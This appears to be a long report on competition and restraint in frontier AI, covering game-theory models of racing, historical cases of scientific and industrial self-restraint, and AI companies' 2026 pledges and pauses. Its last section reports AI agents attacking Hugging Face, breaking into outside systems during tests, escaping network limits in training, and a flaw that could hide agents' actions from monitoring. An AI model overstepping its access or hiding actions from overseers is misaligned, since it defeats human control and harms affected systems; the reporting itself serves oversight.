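A lead of 0.1 is a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. With enmity at 0.5, that lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. If enmity instead fell to 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 would allow complete safety, because the second team would hardly mind losing to a careful leader.

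The same team wins in each of these cases, and the danger depends on how close its nearest rival is. This is a problem for a careful company that tries to influence the industry from just behind the leader. If the leader is 0.4 ahead and a newcomer closes the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2, even if the newcomer never builds anything dangerous. The newcomer can avoid this effect only if the leader is sure the newcomer won't cut its own precautions to win.

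Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less about one another. The table shows the results of their formulas for an enmity of 0.5, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
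| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because then no team can tell that it is weak or that a rival is close. Here it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, but greater enmity between teams can reverse that order. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and gain little by cutting corners. Only weak teams take large risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

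These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or how much a given precaution slows a team down. The race in the model is also a single contest, so a team cannot see a rival cutting corners, respond, and perhaps persuade it to stop.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers who have no wish to beat each other can still take too much risk if any one of them can act alone. If five developers are considering a new kind of system that is unsafe, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 67%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

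If the five had agreed to proceed only when at least three of them judged the system safe, the chance of wrongly proceeding would fall to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate that chance. But if each developer also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, requiring unanimity would block a safe system 67% of the time. The extra caution may be justified when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, but probably isn't for a useful product with modest risks.

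A developer that disagrees with all the others has reason to doubt its own judgement. Suppose it first thought a system equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then judged it safe while the four others judged it dangerous. If all five are equally reliable, with the error rates above, the odds are 64 to 1 that the system is dangerous. A developer can apply this reasoning without any agreement with the others, but it has to know what they concluded and believe that they reported it honestly.

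Real developers' mistakes overlap, since they use similar methods and read each other's research. If all five made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody proceeds would be only 20%. Competition makes it more likely that somebody proceeds, because a company that fears falling behind wants to find its model safe. If that raised each developer's chance of error to 40%, with their errors still independent, at least one would proceed 92% of the time.

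### Models in which developers can respond to each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, unlike in the Armstrong model, developers can watch and respond to each other. Two firms improve their technology at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm keeps developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

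If two firms each see immediately when the other stops development, neither continues past the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carries a 3% chance of ending them. The firm would like to stop if its rival stops too, and it knows that the rival, facing the same odds, will stop once it does. The firms therefore don't need an agreement to stop, and the same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

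Whether a firm benefits from stopping first depends on whether its rival notices. In the paper's numerical example, a firm's future is worth 10 if both firms stop now and about 1.2 if both race until disaster. Stopping first is a gamble because the firm's future is worth only 0.7 if its rival never notices and races on. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In this example, the news would have to be extremely slow for that to happen, because the technology is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a lot. For less dangerous technologies, news has to travel faster to rule out this equilibrium.

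A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. In the same example, suppose a firm takes two periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may either race or stop together. Above 17%, the chance that they race forever falls quickly as each firm becomes more confident that the other is rational.

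Faster detection can at first reduce restraint, because each firm would rather see the other stop first. Suppose a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. Once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 periods, a firm loses so little by waiting to check that the two no longer stop together. Restraint returns only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, because a firm can then stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

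*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model by the same two economists, was published twelve days after Amodei's September call to slow down. In it, two firms each choose their speed at every moment and can resume after a pause. Safety, meaning research on alignment and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster, which does not fall as that firm gets further ahead of safety. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does.

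The result depends on a firm's gain from its own progress (α), its loss from its rival's progress (β), and the speed of safety as a share of full speed (*g*). The middle column of the table uses invented values of 40% a year for the gain, 20% a year for the loss, and half of full speed for safety. "Danger" here is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing as bad for the firms as the actual, changing risk does.

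| Danger of racing | With the invented values | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 10% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 10% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 20% a year | Pacing, but not a race by both whatever happens |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than this, both firms do better when both race. They are in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, because they have no common interest in slowing down. Everyone else may have a very strong interest in their slowing down, but the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. In the example, they would rationally accept a risk of disaster of almost 10% a year.

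Between the limits, the firms are in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, and even that small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down first. Above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, because it avoids some danger before the rival catches up.

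Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, they would fall to 5% and 10%, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. But a leader that is already far ahead of safety may keep racing, since it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, safety could be far behind by the time anybody is close to building it.

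The paper also considers models that a company keeps to itself for a while before deploying them. If safety advances at half of full speed and a firm secretly races for a year, it gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay puts the firms back in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where they cannot sustain pacing even though both prefer it to a race. If the danger is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on progress inside a company.

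This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information, because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are and cannot respond to what rivals do later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to its side of the bargain and can retaliate if it isn't. An evaluator may therefore do good by reporting that a company has kept to the agreed pace, but may do harm by reporting that it is two months behind the leader. In practice, it may be hard to report a company's compliance without also revealing its position in the race.

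### Whether voluntary restraint can be stable

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He lists five conditions that he says together are enough to make cooperation fail: several independent players, a choice that harms others, racing as the better option for each player, a shared loss when everybody races, and no practical way to enforce restraint. He argues that AI development meets all five, and that repeated dealings would not make cooperation work because players would have to be patient, see one another's actions perfectly and expect the game to go on indefinitely. This is a preliminary, single-author paper written with the help of AI models.

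If the third condition holds, and racing is better whatever others do, the pessimistic conclusion follows almost immediately. But Fudenberg and Koh derive each firm's best choice from profits and risk, and find that racing isn't always the better option. Dasdan's main real-world example is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly rivals escalate when each wants to win. It provides little evidence of what they would do with a weapon that might kill the winner, because a country that builds more drones doesn't run a serious risk of being destroyed by them.

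Adding a shared catastrophe to the prisoner's dilemma can change the game. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −10 to everyone, joint restraint is worth 3, and racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well. Racing alone then becomes worse than joint restraint once its risk exceeds about 7%. Two executives with the same ambitions can therefore disagree about which game they are playing because they disagree about the danger. One who thinks the risk is 10% is in a stag hunt, while one who thinks it is 2% is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

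If B is going to race anyway, A's choice depends on whether a second racer adds to the risk. If the risk is 10% no matter how many developers race, A does better by racing. If each racer adds its own independent 10%, the risk with two is 19%. A's expected payoff is then −1.09 from racing and −1.00 from holding back, so holding back is slightly better. Whether a second racer adds to the risk is the same question as whether its system replaces the rival's or adds a danger of its own.

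The prospect of a shared catastrophe encourages restraint only to the extent that developers believe in it, and the most optimistic developer may believe in it very little. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk and agree about it. If one firm instead put the danger at 15% a year and the other at 5%, then with the invented values in the table the first would favour pacing together and the second would race. Askell and colleagues argue that a company that underestimates the risks also makes its more cautious rivals less willing to hold back, because they expect it to race. Shared evidence about danger might therefore encourage restraint more than general appeals to caution would.

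Frontier AI has few developers, which should also help. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four rivals and 39% with nine. In the stag hunt above, where A needs to be at least 50% sure that the others will hold back, restraint would make sense with four rivals but not with nine. But if the leaders slow down, companies behind them have time to catch up, and restraint then needs their cooperation too.

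One developer that always exercises restraint might make others more willing to do so. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites work on repeated dilemmas in which players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more self-interested players. But those players could recover from being let down a few times and learn from it, and developers near superintelligence may not be able to. The paper lists the strategic interactions among AI companies, users and regulators as a question for future research.

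Perhaps the most useful of these points is that a leader can use its lead for safety, because this needs no agreement. In the Armstrong model, the leader can use its whole lead for precautions and still win. When enmity is below 1, it can take precautions that exceed its lead, because the second team would rather let a careful leader win than take a large risk itself. This qualifies the earlier example in which a developer that slowed down halved its chance of being first. Slowing down reduces that chance so much only when a rival is close enough to take advantage.

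However, the lead has to be large, and the company must know how large it is. Companies can see which models their rivals have released but not always what they have built since. A company that underestimates its lead may do less safety work than it has time for, and one that overestimates its lead may do more and be overtaken. The company must also be willing to give up some of its lead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, some leaders keep racing for a while before they pause, which puts their AI development further ahead of their safety work, and others never pause.

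Competition between states may be harder to restrain than competition between companies, because governments can see a rival's victory as a threat to their survival. In the Armstrong model, this corresponds to enmity close to 1, at which even a lead of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would expose each country to the risks of being overtaken, going to war and losing control of AI. Both could be destroyed if either lost control, so they have some of the same reasons for restraint as companies.

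Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that races because it is sure China is racing may be making the typical mistake in a stag hunt, and may well lead China to start racing.

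## What happened when scientists and firms in other fields restrained themselves

Game theory can show when rivals would hold back, but only under assumed payoffs. Physicists, biologists and chemical companies have actually had to decide whether to hold back, with careers and profits at stake. Some of their efforts at restraint lasted and others failed, which gives some idea of what a frontier developer could expect if it held back.

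### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about atomic bombs since the early 1930s. At the end of 1938, scientists in Europe discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, they could split further atoms in a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any such finding from Hitler's Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by preparing for the worst.

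On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons, but said only that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published evidence that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just asked their journal to hold back their papers.

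Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme that would have required physicists to give up fairly little. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, leading British physicists promised support, and a rival team in Washington agreed to withhold its results.

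Joliot refused to stop publishing. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributed this to one published letter, but Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought bombs were many years away. If others published first, his team might struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible. Joliot therefore had some of the doubts of a player in a stag hunt, who will hold back only if assured that the others will too.

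His refusal ended the scheme, and the Columbia group published too. The French team's next paper, in April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Secrecy returned piecemeal. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans carried on. In the spring of 1940, a Columbia administrator persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would be suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June 1940, however, a Berkeley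 team that had not seen the connection with bombs published an essential step towards making plutonium.

The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist who had just become chairman of a committee on uranium publications at the National Research Council, persuade journal editors to send his committee papers on fission before printing them. He told the editors that he expected to publish withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks he had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government involvement.

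Breit had two advantages over Szilard. Editors controlled what appeared in print, so physicists no longer had to rely on each other's private promises, and the fall of France had persuaded many of them that secrecy was necessary. They continued their research and withheld only the publications. Szilard was also pressing the American government to support fission work, and the secrecy may have helped the United States get the bomb before Germany. If AI developers agreed to stop publishing their methods, they might similarly slow rivals who depend on those methods without slowing their own work.

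### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was developing a way to make it when a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, his student Janet Mertz did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

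Other laboratories moved quickly, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For work with other animal DNA they asked only for careful thought. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and called for an international meeting early the next year to review it. The 11 signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were giving up experiments they could easily have done.

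Many scientists protested against the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should go ahead under strict rules.

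The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American biomedical research, issued those rules in July 1976. For each type of experiment, they set a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. They also set a level of biological protection. At the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

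Scientists observed a moratorium on a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, then met to decide what should happen next. The sacrifice was real but small, and they had a set date for reconsidering it. Nobody found out whether the moratorium would have survived if the experiments had proved both dangerous and very profitable.

Some scholars reject Asilomar as a model. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best, mainly accidental escapes from the laboratory. They excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms or the effects on farmers. Those questions came back in the long fight over genetically modified crops. Americans dominated the meeting, and nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy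 complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that such self-regulation may protect scientists' freedom for a while, but argues that it has ultimately made the public distrust them.

The narrow agenda may also have made agreement possible. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists at Asilomar recalls bringing many of its leaders back 25 years later. The consensus was that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately limited the questions. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues take the history of the NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Much of the criticism is compatible with this, because experts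 can often settle a technical question among themselves without having the authority to decide which questions matter. AI developers might likewise agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology without addressing whether anyone should build superintelligence.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

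The company kept the right to decide when the evidence was good enough. It helped pay for research but asked politicians to wait two or three years for the results, and it warned that CFCs supported more than 200,000 American jobs.

DuPont's customers were the first to act on CFCs, starting with Johnson Wax, which announced in 1975 that it would remove them from its spray cans. Other consumer companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed phasing out nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols. European governments rejected a phase-out, so European producers kept selling. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. Frontier AI developers fear a similar loss if they hold back and their rivals don't.

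When the American government proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group to resist them. Scientists then lowered their estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Its chemists had found several candidates, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were still available.

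In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing production of CFCs would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Some in the company also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit was an important reason DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. The two main CFCs no longer made much money. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and it expected few other companies to be able to make them. International limits would create a market for the substitutes. DuPont's support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage. The resulting treaty, the Montreal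 Protocol of September 1987, required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

In early 1988, DuPont still did not think its 1975 commitment required it to stop making CFCs. Three senators asked it to end production that February. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the company stood by the commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a critical case study, reprints the letter. Later that month a scientific panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs three weeks after Heckert's letter, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that the company gave no date for ending production.

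DuPont's executives said they had based the decision on science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects the week it was made. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already settled its direction in 1986, and that the new evidence mainly brought the phase-out forward. The decision came 13 years after the promise, when DuPont had promising substitutes and a treaty bound its rivals. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible has a similar weakness, because Anthropic has the most to lose from stopping and would itself judge whether the condition is met.

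DuPont's decision did influence others. The following month, 15 companies that used CFCs in foam food packaging promised to switch by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Maxwell and Briscoe also think the industry's new position was critical to the 1990 agreement to end CFC production by 2000. The Montreal Protocol eventually stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). But DuPont opposed a ban on HCFCs, substitutes that it planned to sell in large quantities and that still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did.

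### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. In 1989 its main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all the association's members had to join. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, workers' safety and relations with neighbours. But they set their own targets and graded their own progress. The programme did not require outside checks, and by the time researchers first studied its results, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

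*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. It used emissions figures that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, so that a factory would not be treated as dirty merely because it was large.

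King and Lenox found that chemical companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference became statistically insignificant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities, so it doesn't prove that joining slowed companies' improvement, but they found no sign that joining sped it up. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme hadn't caused.

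A simple comparison could still mislead if the firms that joined were the ones that found pollution unusually hard to cut. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a firm's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They could do this because a company joins as a whole, while pollution differs from plant to plant. If local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme. But that pressure should not directly change pollution in Louisiana. The method works only if cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the others, an assumption they also tested.

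They found no reduction in pollution from membership across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, roughly offsetting a year of the industry's usual reductions. Both studies mainly cover the programme before it added outside certification in 2002, so they provide little evidence about the later version.

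King and Lenox suggest that members used the programme as a "smoke screen". If every company displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones, and a careless firm gains most from joining. In its slogan, the industry invited the public to track its performance, but PIRG (1998) reported that campaigners who rang 187 member facilities could not reach anyone to answer their questions at 72 of them.

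King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants that one detailed study found highly successful. Nuclear operators were fewer and competed less, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored the institute. The institute once passed its assessment of one plant to the regulator, which inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

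### How far these cases apply to AI

| | Fission | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who had to hold back** | A few laboratories | A small international field | Fewer than six major producers | 130 to 160 member firms |
| **Cost of waiting** | Lost credit and funding | Months of delay to some experiments | High at first, lower once CFCs earned little | Continuing cost of cleaner plants |
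| **Visibility of cheating** | High for publication, low for research | High once results appeared | Fairly high, through production figures | Low, since firms graded themselves |
| **Substitute** | Delayed publication with dated credit | Safer experiments and weakened bacteria | New chemicals at higher prices | Cleaner processes, often costly |
| **Outside backing** | None in 1939, journals in 1940 | NIH funding | National rules, then a treaty | Almost none |

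Having few participants did not ensure that restraint would last. In 1939 one team's refusal defeated a widely supported plan, while a larger group of biologists kept to their agreement. Where restraint lasted, someone usually controlled something everyone needed. Journal editors controlled publication, the NIH controlled grants, and governments controlled access to the market for CFCs. The trade association behind Responsible Care had the power to expel members but never used it.

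Frontier developers need chips, data centres, investors and customers rather than journals or research grants. Most of the companies they rely on for these earn more when developers build more. Governments could restrict some of these companies.

The commercial stakes are also much higher than they were for biologists in 1974, when recombinant DNA was still mostly university research. *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (McElheny, 2015) recalls that once it became an industry, American politicians began to worry that countries like Japan might take it over. AI companies already face that argument about China. DuPont was giving up a marginal line of business, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with a safer design that its rivals could not easily copy would have DuPont's reason to want rules for everyone, but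 nobody yet has such a design at the frontier.

Rivalry between states both helped and hindered restraint. War persuaded American physicists to accept secrecy, but it also gave governments a strong reason to build the bomb. The countries that negotiated over CFCs were mostly competing for sales, so they could settle many of their differences with money and common rules. In 1990, for example, industrialised countries agreed to a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs. A government that expects its military security to depend on AI is less likely to settle for money.

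Fission is the closest comparison because AI is also developing quickly. About three months after fission was discovered, Joliot's team published evidence that it releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends had not yet put their plan to keep such results secret to other laboratories. Szilard had complained in 1935 that people would think action premature until it was "too late to take any action". The NIH wrote rules for recombinant DNA two years after the moratorium letter, and biologists could wait because the riskiest experiments had stopped. DuPont decided to phase out CFCs 14 years after the first scientific warning. An AI developer that took even two years to act could release several generations of models in the meantime.

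Developers could still copy the form of the 1974 letter by deferring a few named activities, such as letting models train their successors without human review, until a fixed date when they would reconsider. But a biologist who broke the moratorium gained little unless he published the result, which would have exposed him, whereas an AI company can get the full benefit of a forbidden method by using it internally without publishing anything.

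## What AI companies have promised, paused and resumed

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This was the best-known promise of restraint in frontier AI, and it was tied to a condition rather than a date, unlike the biologists' moratorium of 1974. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, but later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI paused or delayed some of their work.

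### The pledge and its withdrawal

Under the policy, Anthropic assigned its models to "AI Safety Levels" according to the harm they could do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying themselves onto other computers. Each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models grew faster than the company's ability to follow the safety procedures.

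Anthropic wrote the levels itself and could revise them with its board's approval. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had already dropped a smaller promise this way. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define level 4, including the warning signs it would test for, before it trained a level 3 model. It then released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, after testers found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then the policy described in general terms which abilities would put a model at level 4, but it lacked the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic had published the change, though not prominently, and anyone who had relied on the original promise could hold the company only to the current version.

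Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the pause pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now sets its own safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades its own progress. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that Anthropic replaced the only provision that could have stopped a release with one that documents the release.

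Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by a single company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company pausing does not make the world safer if the others keep racing. Anthropic expanded on this argument in June, according to Quartz (2026), writing that a pause by one company would change who leads the field but would not lead to the wider deliberation society needs. Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

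*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about the policy's aims, adds that those aims never depended on unbreakable promises. One aim was to get many developers to adopt the same precautions, so that governments could more easily require them later. A precaution can help with that even if each company remains free to drop it. This argument works well for practices such as publishing safety tests, which Anthropic kept, but less well for a promise to pause. If the company that pioneered it has given it up because of competition, the promise is hard to present to lawmakers as normal practice. They might instead conclude that only a law would bind companies. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for that competition. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to Atlas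 Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

Anthropic's rule, which makes restraint depend on having a lead, fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can use its lead to take precautions and still win. But only one company can have a significant lead at a time, so if every developer adopted the rule, it would restrain at most one of them. In a close race, which is the most dangerous kind, it would restrain none of them.

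### The pauses of 2026

The table sets out what the two companies did between the summer and the end of November.

| Act | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Lost training time, and a later start for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some training too |
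| Anthropic's paused training environments, summer | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cyber tests | Several weeks | Lost training time and test results | OpenAI paused some training too |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent got past network limits on 20 September | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | At most 11 days, until 1 October | Lost training time, and internet access during training | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
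| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in its own safety tests | A public release planned for October | No end date | A flagship release | Google and Anthropic released new models |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None, according to Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Up to six weeks of its lead, partly recovered | Google released another model on 18 November |
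| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None, according to Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | Probably a few days per model | OpenAI called for limits but set no threshold |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Misuse safeguards below its own standard | General release of new frontier models | Until the safeguards improve | Postponed launches | As above |

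OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also introduced tools to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the model automatically.

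OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting. The company said an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access on 20 September. It halted that run, then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access barred.

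The September pause led OpenAI to change how it trains its models, but outsiders could not tell whether the change was enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

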